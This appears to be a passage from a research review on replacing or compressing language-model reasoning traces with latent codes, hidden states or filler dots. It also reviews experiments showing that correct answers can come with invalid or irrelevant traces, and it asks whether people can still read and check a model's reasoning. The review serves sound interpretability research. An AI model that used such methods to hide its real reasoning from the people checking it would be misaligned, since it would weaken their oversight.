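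In two earlier planning projects that Tian also worked on, a network compressed the whole input sequence. Su, Zhu and colleagues instead leave the later part of the trace as text. They argue that a pretrained language model can already use words, and that the remaining text helps it connect the unfamiliar codes to what it has learned.

When the codes come first, the model has to switch from codes to text only once. Token Assorted suggests that this fixed pattern is easier to learn than a scattered one, particularly with limited training data. In its tests, replacing random chunks instead of the first ones gave lower average accuracy at all three model sizes.

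The start of a solution may also be the easiest part to compress. One test question asks for the difference between 120% of 30 and 130% of 20. A model trained on ordinary traces began its answer with a sentence that restated the question and a plan to calculate each value first. That sentence contains no calculation and is roughly 30 tokens long, about as many as two codes replace. A decoder that already has the question should need very little information to rebuild it.

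Latent codes can preserve some of what the text they replace contained. Using them for the start of a trace therefore does not necessarily conflict with the advice in *EPiC*, which recommends keeping the start when deleting text from a trace.

### Random lengths instead of stages

The new tokens are a challenge for a language model that has trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text but no codes. Earlier methods for removing or replacing reasoning steps handled a similar difficulty by training in stages. For codes, this would mean starting with a small m and increasing it in steps up to a limit. Su, Zhu and colleagues object that training in stages is complicated, takes more computation and needs careful tuning. They instead draw m at random, which requires only one stage, and report that this also led to better accuracy.

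The random draw probably also helps because a phrase that becomes a code in one example can remain as text in a similar one, so the model sees both forms throughout training. It is also trained to switch from codes to text at many different points. If m were always 128, the model would never be trained to write the opening of a solution in words, or to continue in words after only two codes.

### Writing codes without the VQ-VAE

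When the trained language model answers a question, it generates the opening marker, the latent codes and the closing marker one token at a time, without using the VQ-VAE, and then continues in text.

In one published example, the model had to compute the number of ways to choose 2 items from 15. It wrote the codes 888, 744, 196, 92 and 557, then gave the formula 15!/(2! × 13!) in text, simplified it and reached the correct answer, 105. At 16 tokens per code, the five codes stand for 80 tokens of text, but they take up only seven tokens, including the two markers.

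The text can resume mid-sentence because a chunk ends after 16 tokens, regardless of where the sentence ends. In an answer about a man saving for a $300 bike, the first words after the codes are "need to calculate how much more money he needs". The codes presumably stand for an opening such as "To find out how many days Mark has to save, we".

The model also determines how many codes to write, if any. In training, m was drawn independently of the problem. Under the table's assumptions, about 77% of the training responses begin with the opening marker, so a model that had learned this mixture would begin with it about as often when sampled. In the mathematics tests, however, Su, Zhu and colleagues always took the most probable token, which should make the model start with codes almost every time. A user could in principle force a plain-text trace by supplying an ordinary first word, much as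 the first token selects Dualformer's mode.

During training, the encoder produced each code from a passage of text. When the model answers a new question, there is no such passage. The model predicts code 888 directly from the question, then 744 from the question and 888. It therefore generates the codes without first writing out the reasoning in full, and running the VQ-VAE's decoder on them would produce text that the model had never written.

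## What do latent codes do to accuracy and length?

Su, Zhu and colleagues tested latent codes on three artificial tasks and on mathematics problems. They mainly compared models that use the codes with one trained on the same kind of examples with complete text traces.

### A maze with keys, and two sets of logic problems

In the Keys-Finding Maze, the player has to fetch the keys to coloured doors one at a time. ProntoQA and ProsQA consist of statements about made-up categories, such as "every yumpus is a rempus", and the model has to find the chain of statements that answers a question. ProsQA is harder because it has more chains that don't lead to the answer.

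| Task | Solution-only | Complete trace | With codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys-Finding Maze | 3%, 645 tokens | 43%, 1,312 tokens | 62.8%, 375 tokens |
| ProntoQA | 93.8%, 3 tokens | 98.8%, 93 tokens | 100%, 8 tokens |
| ProsQA | 76.7%, 8 tokens | 77.5%, 49 tokens | 96.2%, 11 tokens |

A maze counts as solved if any of ten sampled plans reaches the goal, even by a roundabout route. On 300 test mazes, the model with codes solved about 60 more than the model with complete traces, which is far too many to be due to chance. The maze gain is 19.8 points in the paper's table but 15 in its text. For ProsQA, the gain is 18.7 points in the table and 17.5 in the text.

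The length of the maze responses is harder to explain. The replacement rule can save at most 238 tokens, yet these responses are 937 tokens shorter. They are also 270 tokens shorter than the solution-only model's responses, which contain no trace. The rule is supposed to leave the plan as text, so either the codes also replaced part of the plan or the maze experiment used a different rule. However, Su, Zhu and colleagues write that they used the same strategy in all their experiments.

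On ProsQA, the answer takes 8.2 tokens and the trace takes 41.2. At 16 tokens per code, the trace would compress to 2.6 codes, for a total of 10.8 tokens, close to the published average of 10.9. So the model seems to have written its reasoning entirely in codes, and the count seems to exclude the two markers.

### The same logic problems without a codebook

Other methods do just as well on these logic problems. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, another FAIR method. A transformer normally turns its last internal vector, the hidden state, into a token and takes that token as its next input. Coconut feeds the hidden state back in directly. Training begins with complete text traces and replaces one more reasoning step with hidden states at each stage, until no text is left in the trace.

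Coconut takes the idea of stages from implicit chain of thought (iCoT), which removes the trace bit by bit without replacing it. Hao and colleagues also tested two variants of their own training schedule. One replaced the hidden states with pause tokens, which are meaningless but give the network extra computation before it answers. The other left the hidden states out without replacing them. All the models in this table are versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

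| Between question and answer | ProntoQA | ProsQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text trace | 98.8% | 77.5% | 42.9% |
| Nothing, trained on answers only | 93.8% | 76.7% | 16.5% |
| Nothing, after removal in stages (iCoT) | 99.8% | 98.2% | 30.0% |
| Hidden states (Coconut) | 99.8% | 97.0% | 34.1% |
| Pause tokens, on Coconut's schedule | 100.0% | 96.6% | 24.1% |
| Nothing, on Coconut's schedule | 99.9% | 95.5% | 21.6% |
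| Latent codes (Token Assorted) | 100% | 96.2% | |

The first two rows exactly match Token Assorted's baselines on both logic tasks, including the token counts. Su, Zhu and colleagues presumably reused those results, but they left iCoT and Coconut out of their table. On ProsQA, iCoT is two points more accurate than the latent-code model and uses fewer tokens (8.2 versus 10.9). The latent-code model also trained for longer than Coconut, with about 114 passes through ProsQA (16,000 steps of 128 examples) versus 50.

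Hao and colleagues attribute Coconut's success to its hidden states, which can give some weight to several next steps at once. A model that writes out its reasoning has to commit to one path early, and when it gets stuck it may invent a link that the problem does not contain. In one example, Coconut's first choice had a probability of 0.33, but one step later it put 0.87 on a category from a different branch.

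That can't be the main reason for the gain on ProsQA, because the model with nothing in place of the text scored 95.5%. In a direct test, *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) replaced the latent vectors with the average vector for each position, and accuracy on the two logic tasks changed by between −0.1 and +0.2 points. On grade-school mathematics, the latent vectors did carry useful information.

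So the increase from 77.5% to 96.2% is weak evidence for codes as such. It mostly shows that GPT-2 can learn to solve ProsQA internally, and that making it write the steps in words hinders it. Mathematics is the better test because a text trace clearly helps there.

### Seven mathematics tests

For mathematics, Su, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of Llama on MetaMathQA, which is derived from MATH and GSM8K, so only those two of the seven tests resemble the training data. Each entry below gives accuracy with text traces, then with latent codes.

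| Test | Questions | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 10.5 → 14.7% | 21.9 → 26.1% | 32.9 → 37.2% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 42.7 → 48.7% | 69.7 → 73.8% | 80.1 → 84.1% |
| Gaokao 2023 | 30 | 10.0 → 10.0% | 16.7 → 23.3% | 16.7 → 30.0% |
| DeepMind-Math | 1,000 | 3.4 → 14.6% | 27.3 → 27.1% | 39.3 → 41.3% |
| College-Math | 2,818 | 17.1 → 20.5% | 30.9 → 32.9% | 41.9 → 44.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 675 | 1.5 → 1.8% | 2.2 → 4.2% | 7.3 → 10.2% |
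| TheoremQA | 800 | 9.8 → 11.3% | 11.6 → 13.5% | 15.8 → 18.4% |
| Average | | 13.6 → 17.4% | 25.8 → 28.7% | 33.4 → 37.9% |

The bottom row gives recalculated averages because the four published averages for the two smaller models do not match the scores above them. The average gain for the 8B model is 5.3 points in the running text but 4.5 in the table.

The largest gain in the abstract is 13.3 points on Gaokao, a set of 30 questions from China's college entrance examination. The model went from five correct answers to nine. Those four extra answers account for more than 40% of the 8B model's average gain, which falls from 4.5 to 3.0 points without Gaokao.

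If every question counts equally, which is fairer, the 8B model goes from 38.3% to 41.6%, or about 390 more correct answers out of 11,642. The standard error of that difference is about 0.6 points, so the gain is not due to chance in which questions were chosen. It could still be partly due to chance in training, since each score seems to come from a single run.

At 8B, the pause-token baseline beats the model with latent codes on MATH, scoring 39.6% against 37.2% and using 469 tokens per answer instead of 572. On GSM8K it scores 79.5% with 119 tokens, almost as good as the text model's 80.1% with 210. It does badly on the five less familiar tests, for instance scoring 25.1% on College-Math against 44.0% with codes, and its overall average is only 25.9%.

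That comparison may be flawed, though. On Gaokao, the three pause-token models score 2.0%, 4.1% and 6.1%. These scores are impossible on a 30-question test, but they match one, two and three correct answers out of 49. If the pause-token models took a different version of the test, their other scores outside MATH and GSM8K may not be comparable either.

### Better training data

In an appendix, Su, Zhu and colleagues repeat the 8B experiment with DART-Math, a training set that concentrates on difficult problems. The text model averages 40.4% accuracy and the model with codes 40.8%. Without Gaokao, both average 42.1%. The codes still shorten responses by 14%, from 529 tokens to 453, although the printed figure is 16%.

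Changing the training data therefore raised the text model's average by 7 points, more than codes did on MetaMathQA, and with the new data codes had no clear advantage in accuracy. A 14% reduction in length at equal accuracy is still useful, but only one training set supports the claim that codes make a model reason better.

Su, Zhu and colleagues tried to explain the gains on MetaMathQA by comparing how much attention the text model and the model with latent codes give to each word of a question. In two example questions, the model with codes gives more weight to numbers and to words that imply an operation, such as "earns". In one, Mark has $50, earns $10 a day and wants a $300 bike. The text model added 50 and 300 and answered 35 days, while the model with codes gave the correct answer, 25. Two questions are too few to show whether the change in attention caused the better answers.

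A simpler explanation is that any random variation in the traces helps. In the Dualformer experiments, adding some plans without traces to the training data produced most of the gain in accuracy. The matching control for latent codes would delete the first tokens of each trace without replacing them, but Su, Zhu and colleagues do not report one.

### Where the saved tokens come from

Across the three model sizes, responses with latent codes are on average 17% shorter than those with text traces. This table shows the token savings.

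| Test | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 145 | 133 | 52 |
| GSM8K | 9 | 13 | 16 |
| Gaokao 2023 | 82 | 205 | 10 |
| DeepMind-Math | 199 | 53 | 30 |
| College-Math | 118 | 78 | 34 |
| OlympiadBench | 247 | 334 | 190 |
| TheoremQA | 161 | 89 | 123 |
| Average | 137 (21%) | 129 (20%) | 65 (11%) |

It seems to be a coincidence that the 8B model's average saving of 65 tokens is so close to the 67 implied by the training mixture. Savings on individual tests range from 10 to 190 tokens, and the smaller models save about twice as much on average under the same replacement rule.

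Latent codes can't account for all of the reduction in length. On OlympiadBench, the 1B and 3B models save 247 and 334 tokens, but the longest permitted run of codes would save only 238. Some of the ordinary text must have become shorter too. Small models often repeat themselves when they fail at a hard problem, so avoiding a few of these long answers could lower the average length a lot.

GSM8K probably gives the cleanest measurement, because its answers are short and the larger models get most of them right. The models save 9, 13 and 16 tokens on it, compared with the 13 saved by using one code with its two markers.

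Always taking the most probable token may explain why the models write so few codes. After one to five codes, the training mixture gives the closing marker a probability of roughly 11% to 17% and spreads the rest over 1,024 possible codes. If no single code is more probable than the marker, the model writes the marker and the codes end. The model would therefore keep writing codes only where the next one is easy to predict, as in a stock opening that restates the question.

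### Hiding some of the reasoning, or all of it

The most informative experiment in Token Assorted varies which part of the trace is replaced with codes. The main method replaces a random number of tokens at the start. Su, Zhu and colleagues also tried replacing the whole trace, replacing it in stages, and giving each 16-token chunk a 50% chance of being replaced, regardless of its position. The table gives average accuracy over the seven tests, recalculated for the two smaller models.

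| What the codes replace | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (complete text trace) | 13.6% | 25.8% | 33.4% |
| The first 0 to 256 tokens | 17.4% | 28.7% | 37.9% |
| A random half of the chunks | 16.5% | 23.4% | 36.3% |
| More of the trace in each stage | 7.7% | 10.9% | 15.8% |
| The whole trace | 5.6% | 11.8% | 15.0% |
| No trace and no codes (solution-only) | 4.6% | 6.7% | 9.6% |

A text trace raises the 8B model's accuracy by almost 24 points over answering directly. When codes replace all of the text, the gain shrinks to between five and six points, and accuracy on GSM8K falls from 80.1% to 19.9%. Codes can replace part of a mathematics solution, but a solution made only of codes is not much better than answering directly.

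Su, Zhu and colleagues attribute this to having no text left to connect the codes to ordinary language. Two other reasons are plausible. First, a code carries at most 10 bits, which may be enough to indicate "restate the question and announce a plan" but is too little to record several intermediate results. Second, codes reduce the amount of computation before the answer. A 500-token trace becomes about 31 codes, so the decoder runs about 31 times instead of 500, and each run has to do the computation previously spread over 16 tokens.

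The position of the hidden text seems to matter less, at least for the largest model. Hiding the start beats hiding random chunks by 1.6 points on average, but that lead comes from Gaokao, where the model gets nine answers right instead of five. On the other six tests, hiding random chunks averages 39.7% and hiding the start averages 39.2%. For the 3B model, hiding the start is clearly better, by about five points.

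This result deserves more attention than the paper gives it, because replacing half of the chunks would hide about 250 tokens in a 500-token trace, while the main method hides 73 on average. If the 8B model also wrote that many codes when answering, its responses would be much shorter for about the same accuracy. Su, Zhu and colleagues publish no response lengths for this experiment, so it is unclear whether the model did this.

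The collapse in accuracy in the staged version is puzzling. Su, Zhu and colleagues say this version gradually replaces the entire trace, but also that it replaces 16 more tokens in each of eight passes through the data. That comes to at most 128 tokens, while GSM8K traces have about 200 tokens and MATH traces over 600. If the 16-token schedule is taken literally, most of the text in a typical MATH solution was never replaced.

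If that reading is right, hiding too much text cannot fully explain the collapse. A model whose last pass always hides the same 128 tokens is not trained in that pass to write the opening in words or to switch to text earlier. If the codes did replace everything by the end, the staged version only confirms the result for the whole trace. The description does not make clear which of these happened, and no published curve plots accuracy against the share of text hidden, so the point between half and all at which the 8B model fails is unknown.

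GPT-2 also loses accuracy on GSM8K when Coconut replaces all of the text, but the loss is milder. In the earlier table, it scores 34.1% with Coconut, 42.9% with a written trace and 16.5% when it answers directly, so Coconut keeps two thirds of the benefit of the written trace. The loss may be milder because a hidden state has hundreds of dimensions and can hold more than a code. But the text traces in that experiment averaged only 25 tokens, so there was also much less to compress.

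### Later methods with codes for the whole trace

Two methods from 2026 replace the whole trace with discrete tokens and lose less accuracy than Token Assorted did. In *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) turn each written trace into an image, compress the image with a network built for reading documents, and match the result to a codebook of 10,000 entries. The language model learns to write these codes and then the answer. Reinforcement learning then gives one reward for correct answers and another for codes that decode into useful reasoning.

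*Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) doesn't use a separate compression network. It gives the model a set of 64 new tokens with no assigned meaning, and the model can write up to 128 tokens from this set per question. In the first phase of training, the new tokens can draw on a written trace but the answer cannot, so anything useful in the trace has to reach the answer through those tokens. The model then practises writing the tokens from the question alone. After three rounds of this, reinforcement learning improves the result.

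The table compares both methods with text traces and with models trained only on answers. All the models are from the Qwen3 family. MATH-500 contains 500 problems from MATH, GPQA-Diamond contains difficult science questions, and AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition.

| Study and model | Test | Trained on answers only | Codes | Text trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang, 4B | GSM8K | 27.4% | 62.2%, 6.5 tokens | 83.1%, 120 tokens |
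| Chang, 8B | MATH-500 | 33.5% | 54.0%, 30 tokens | 69.4%, 311 tokens |
| Ramji, 8B | MATH-500 | 85.8% | 90.8%, 144 tokens | 92.6%, 1,671 tokens |
| Ramji, 8B | GPQA-Diamond | 39.4% | 50.5%, 174 tokens | 51.5%, 1,382 tokens |
| Ramji, 8B | AIME 2025 | 18.9% | 24.4%, 3,438 tokens | 25.6%, 9,343 tokens |

Chang and colleagues' latent codes keep about 60% of the benefit of a text trace while using roughly a tenth of the tokens or fewer. Much of that benefit comes from reinforcement learning. Without it, the GSM8K score is 47.4%. Their text model had no reinforcement learning, so a fair comparison would probably show a larger gap. The loss also varies by test. The codes trail text by less than a point on MultiArith, a set of easy word problems, but score 19.3% on GSM-Hard, where text scores 52.3%.

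Ramji and colleagues report much better results, and their text model did get reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, codes lower accuracy by 1.8 points and use over 90% fewer tokens. The AIME result is less impressive than it looks, because the model presumably still does much of its reasoning in ordinary text. It can write at most 128 codes, so at least 3,300 of its 3,438 tokens are text in the answer. The AIME scores fit 22 and 23 correct answers out of 90 (three attempts at 30 questions), a difference too small to show which method is more accurate.

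The two studies also differ on how well Qwen3 performs without writing out its reasoning. Ramji and colleagues report 78.6% on MATH-500 for a pause-token version of the 8B model that produces 142 tokens. If 128 of those are pauses, as the set-up implies, only about 14 are left for the answer. Chang and colleagues get 33.5% from an 8B model of the same family that can also process images, when it answers directly. With a baseline near 80%, using codes can change accuracy little in either direction. The choice of model and training data probably matters here, and comparing both methods on one model would help.

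Results for iCoT vary just as widely. It reaches 30.0% on GSM8K with GPT-2, which has about 117 million parameters, and 29.6% in Token Assorted with a Llama model almost 70 times as large. Chang and colleagues list 13.5% for it with Qwen3-4B, below the 27.4% for direct answers. Ramji and colleagues measure 88.6% for it on MATH-500, only 1.2 points below ordinary training on text traces.

Token Assorted's version of iCoT at 8B also generated 363 tokens per answer, although the method is meant to output only the answer. Its low average accuracy, 18.3%, may therefore reflect the difficulty of setting up iCoT on long solutions more than the method itself.

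Chang and colleagues call their method the first discrete latent reasoning framework, but Token Assorted appeared more than a year earlier and is not among their baselines. Ramji and colleagues cite Token Assorted but do not rerun it. The survey *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) groups it with methods that replace spans of text with compact latent tokens. *Fast Thinking for Large Language Models* (2025) also uses a learned codebook, but it blends the entries into continuous vectors and inserts them partway through the network, so the model never writes a code as a token.

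As of October 2026, nobody seems to have independently rerun Token Assorted or tested its codes on a model that reasons at length. Ramji and colleagues came closest with AIME, but they switched off Qwen3's thinking mode. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B averaged 11,395 tokens per answer on AIME 2024. Token Assorted's rule saves at most 238 tokens, or 2% of that. To shorten such answers substantially, codes would have to replace most of the trace, and in Token Assorted's own experiments accuracy collapsed when codes replaced all of it.

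## Does the answer depend on what the trace says?

Writing a trace helps a model solve large mazes, but this doesn't show that the plan comes from the search in the trace. FAIR's scores can't establish whether it does. The optimal rate is calculated without checking the trace, and the exact-match score counts a correct plan after a faulty trace as a failure, so neither measures how often only the trace or only the plan is correct.

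In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues in Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University directly tested the connection between the trace and the answer. They trained transformers on A* traces in FAIR's notation and wrote a program to check the traces the models produced.

### A program that replays the search

Valmeekam and colleagues generated two sets of 500,000 mazes each on 30 × 30 grids. One set followed FAIR's method of placing walls at random. The other used Wilson's algorithm, which carves corridors so that there is only one route between any two open cells. They trained a separate model with about 380 million parameters on each set, starting from random weights. Each model trained for 255,000 steps of eight mazes, or about four passes through its set.

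The checker keeps its own frontier and closed set and updates them with each clause in the trace. It rejects the trace as soon as a clause is malformed, includes a wall cell, adds a new cell that doesn't border the one just expanded, or expands a cell that isn't on the frontier. The trace must also reach the goal, and the plan must match the route the trace implies. The listed checks don't cover costs or the order in which cells are expanded, so a trace may pass without being a correct A* search.

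Each model generated one response per test maze, and any plan that reached the goal counted as correct. The Wilson model solved 79.9% of new Wilson mazes, and 97.7% of its correct plans came with a valid trace. The model trained on FAIR's type of maze solved 56.2% of new mazes of that type, and 81.1% of its correct plans came with a valid trace.

Some of that second gap may be harmless. In a maze with loops, a model can write a correct plan that takes a different route from the one in its trace, and the checker counts this as an invalid trace. This explanation doesn't apply to Wilson mazes, which have only one route from start to goal.

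Trace validity also falls on longer searches. Another model was trained on 50,000 Wilson mazes with traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On new mazes in that range, its plans were correct 67.8% of the time, and 87.9% of the correct plans had valid traces. On mazes with traces of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, accuracy fell to 16.2% and validity to 51.8%.

Valmeekam and colleagues also ran their checker on FAIR's maze models, which imitate A* and have 15 to 175 million parameters. They found a significant number of correct plans with invalid traces. This test did not include the bootstrapped Sokoban model.

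In the published results, correct plans and valid traces were strongly correlated, although the researchers describe a "pronounced lack of correlation" between them. The model trained on FAIR's type of maze solved 45% of 5,000 test mazes of five types. The published rates imply that about 3,000 of its traces were invalid, and only about 300 of those (10%) came with a correct plan. This doesn't prove that the plan depends on the trace, because difficult mazes may cause both kinds of failure.

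### Traces from the wrong maze

To test whether a trace's content matters, Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled the traces among the training mazes. Each example then had a maze, a search trace from a different maze, and the correct plan for the first maze. The models learned to write well-formed searches that were unrelated to the task, and none of their traces were valid.

The table shows the share of correct plans on five types of maze. Kruskal and depth-first mazes have no loops, and the drunkard's walk produces open caves.

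| Training data | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | FAIR's type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, no traces | 10.0% | 6.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9% | 83.2% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3% | 85.0% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| FAIR's type, correct traces | 40.8% | 44.6% | 19.9% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| FAIR's type, swapped traces | 45.8% | 51.0% | 29.0% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

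Training on swapped traces helps as much as training on correct ones for Wilson mazes, and far more for mazes of FAIR's type. A second training run with different starting weights gave a similar result on FAIR's type, 86.8% with swapped traces against 64.9% with correct ones.

Surprisingly, the model trained on correct traces did worse than the one trained on irrelevant traces. The first model may rely on its trace, so that an error in a long search spoils the plan, while the second may have learned to ignore its trace. The model with correct traces may also have needed more training. It was trained on about 2 million examples, while FAIR's maze models were trained on 6.4 million.

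A smaller experiment with 50,000 Wilson mazes supports the idea that models can rely on the content of traces. Accuracy first fell as the share of swapped traces rose, then recovered as it approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that traces need to be consistent rather than correct, but a few wrong traces should have done no harm if the model never used their content.

The researchers then trained the models further with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct plans. On FAIR's type of maze, the plan accuracy of the model trained on correct traces rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct plans with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The model trained on swapped traces reached 98.5% plan accuracy.

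The result looks different in a pretrained language model. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the A* traces written as English sentences.

| Fine-tuning data | Wilson | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Correct traces | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Swapped traces | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

They call this largely consistent with their main results. It again shows that a model can solve mazes while writing irrelevant searches. But here the swapped traces do no better than plans alone, and correct traces add 21 points on depth-first mazes.

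### What the length of a trace tracks

A model can write a long trace for an easy problem, though people often take a longer trace as a sign that it is thinking harder about a harder one. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, tested this assumption by giving a model trained on Wilson mazes 100 grids with no walls. It found a working plan for five of them, and on some it kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens. Dualformer failed in a similar way on mazes with few walls.

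Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length depends on how closely a maze resembles the training data, not on its difficulty. Correlations later published by Valmeekam and colleagues support part of this. The rank correlation between the length of the model's trace and the length of A*'s was 0.98 on new Wilson mazes and 0.02 on FAIR's type of maze. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the mazes by either length gives the same order.

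However, the Wilson model solved none of FAIR's mazes, so the 0.02 comes only from failed searches. Palod and colleagues attribute the match on familiar types of maze to approximate recall, but the model had never seen those particular mazes, so it had no searches of them to recall. A better reading is that trace length follows difficulty while the model imitates A* successfully, and becomes meaningless when the imitation fails.

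### Dots instead of steps

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, removed the trace's content altogether. They trained a small transformer with 34 million parameters to answer after a row of dots. These filler tokens are the same for every question, so they carry no information about it.

Their main task, 3SUM, is to decide whether a list contains three items whose sum ends in 0 in every position. For example, the list (0, 5), (7, 5), (2, 2), (1, 3) has a solution because the last three items add up to (10, 10). With lists of 12 items, the model with dots was always right. A model that answered immediately scored 66%, close to chance on this data, even though it trained for five times as many passes.

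The dots help because the network computes internal vectors at every position, and later positions can use them. The network can add one pair of items at one dot and a different pair at another, then look for a matching third item in a later layer. Hundreds of dots therefore allow hundreds of parallel calculations, but the number of layers limits how many sequential steps each can have. Unlike written steps, dots don't raise that limit, so they only help with problems that split into parallel parts.

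According to the theory that Pfau and colleagues cite, a network can't find routes through mazes of every size in parallel. But the theory concerns problems that grow without limit, so it doesn't rule out a network that handles every 30 × 30 maze in parallel.

The model also had to learn how to use the dots. Half of its training examples contained written sums of every pair, which showed it a method that works in parallel. When Pfau and colleagues trained it on dots alone, it scored about 71% on lists of 14 items, no better than it did without dots. Training on written solutions in which each step depended on the last helped in only one of nine runs, and the model from that run barely used the dots.

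At the time, large language models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler tokens on ordinary tests. Some newer models benefit from them without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) found that filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. But a large Qwen3 model gained only a little on a spelling task and nothing on addition.

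Brauer and colleagues also showed that the computation at the dots affects the answer. They ran DeepSeek V3 on pairs of questions that differed in one fact, then copied its internal state at 100 dots from the first run into the second. In the second run, this moved the first question's answer from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

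### Three explanations and how to separate them

A trace might improve a plan for at least three reasons. Its tokens may give the model room for extra computation, regardless of their content. Training on traces may make the model better at mazes even when it doesn't write a trace. Or the model may search as it writes the trace and take the plan from the result.

For models trained on swapped traces, the results are evidence against the last of these, but they don't distinguish between the other two. Even a trace from the wrong maze contains accurate information about which cells are neighbours and how far apart cells are, and learning to predict it might help with any maze. The following tests would distinguish between all three.

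| Test | Extra computation | Better training | Use of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train with traces, then answer without one | Accuracy falls | Accuracy holds | Accuracy falls |
| Use dots instead of traces in training and testing | Accuracy holds | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |
| Change a trace so that it leads to a different shortest route | Plan stays the same | Plan stays the same | Plan follows the trace |

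The 3 × 3 maze would suit the last test because it has two shortest plans. Researchers could give the same model a valid trace for each plan and see which plan it writes each time.

FAIR's mixture controls approximate the first test. When 10% of the training data was bare plans, a model that answered 30 × 30 mazes without a trace kept about 70% of the gain over the solution-only model. Better training therefore seems to explain much of the improvement on mazes, at least when a model gets 64 attempts. The rest could come from extra computation or from using the search.

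Pfau and colleagues' models failed when trained with dots alone, which also makes extra computation a less likely explanation for the swapped-trace results. The maze models never saw a relevant trace either, so nothing in their training showed them what to compute while writing. This may be easier to learn for mazes than for 3SUM, and only the test with dots would settle the question.

### Problems in which each step needs the last

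Results on arithmetic suggest more clearly that the model uses the trace's content. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) repeated the swapped-trace experiment on artificial word problems. Two of the authors, Palod and Kambhampati, also worked on the maze study, so this isn't an independent replication.

Each problem involves quantities such as the number of manatees in a salt marsh and the number of organs in each manatee, and describes how some depend on others. The trace works out one quantity per sentence, and a program can check each sentence against the problem. The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters on problems of up to 15 operations and tested them on problems of up to 23 operations. All arithmetic is modulo 23 (only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts), and a model that always answered 0 would be right about 15% of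 the time.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Here swapped traces are worse than no trace. The 81.7% is as high as it is only because most of the test problems are short, and the network can solve those without writing anything useful. On problems with 15 operations, correct traces raise accuracy by 74 points over no trace, while swapped traces lower it.

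Scrambling the first tenth of the sentences made every trace invalid but did not reduce accuracy. The tokens were all still there, and the first steps often just copy numbers from the problem, so the model probably lost little that it needed. Scrambling more of the trace reduced accuracy substantially.

Puduppully and colleagues suggest that swapped traces do well on mazes because the unfamiliar mazes differ in structure but stay on the same grid, whereas harder arithmetic problems need a longer chain of steps. This fits the theory that filler tokens can't replace a long chain in which each step needs the result of the previous one.

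Puduppully and colleagues also found that a model trained only on correct traces can give correct answers with invalid traces. On problems with 23 operations, 750 of the correct answers (31.6%) had invalid traces. But many of these errors could not have changed the answer. In 377 of the 750 traces, a step used the wrong quantity. In 234 of those, the step's inputs or result had the right value anyway, and in another 119, a later step multiplied the error by zero. A model that calculates its answer from its trace would also get these problems right, so these cases are not evidence that the model ignores its trace. Most of the other invalid traces were malformed, which makes them harder to interpret.

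Two other papers support the view that content matters. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) found that keeping only the numbers and symbols in written calculations had little effect on accuracy, which suggests that traces mainly store intermediate results. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training* (2026) compared A* traces with those from Dijkstra's algorithm, which searches without an estimate of the remaining distance. On one set of logic problems, A* traces produced more accurate and more efficient models. On another set with a much larger search space, Dijkstra traces gave the best accuracy but led to long searches. If only the number of tokens mattered, the choice of algorithm should have made less difference.

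A model may use its trace without carrying out the algorithm that the trace appears to record. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) reports that transformers trained on logs of searches with dead ends learned to rely on patterns in the search history instead of checking the current position. *State over Tokens* (2025) proposes treating reasoning tokens as a store for the state of a computation, and this state may differ in meaning from the words. Kambhampati's group goes further in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) and objects to calling these tokens thoughts.

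### What this means for compression

If a model makes little use of part of a trace, deleting that part should barely reduce accuracy. That would help explain why Dualformer could halve its maze traces without losing accuracy, and why Token Assorted could replace the opening of a mathematics solution but not all of it.

Reinforcement learning made traces less valid on the type of maze FAIR used, and bootstrapping may have made Searchformer's traces less valid too. Running a similar checker on its Sokoban traces from before and after bootstrapping would show whether it did.

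Almost a fifth of the correct plans on FAIR's type of maze came with a trace that failed the check, so even a full A* trace was weaker evidence of how a model computed its plan than it seemed.

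## Can a person still read and check the reasoning?

A person may read a trace to check the answer or to learn how the model reached it. After the swapped-trace experiments, we can't assume that a trace records how the model found its plan. But a correct trace can still help a reader check the answer, just as a reader can check a proof without knowing how it was found.

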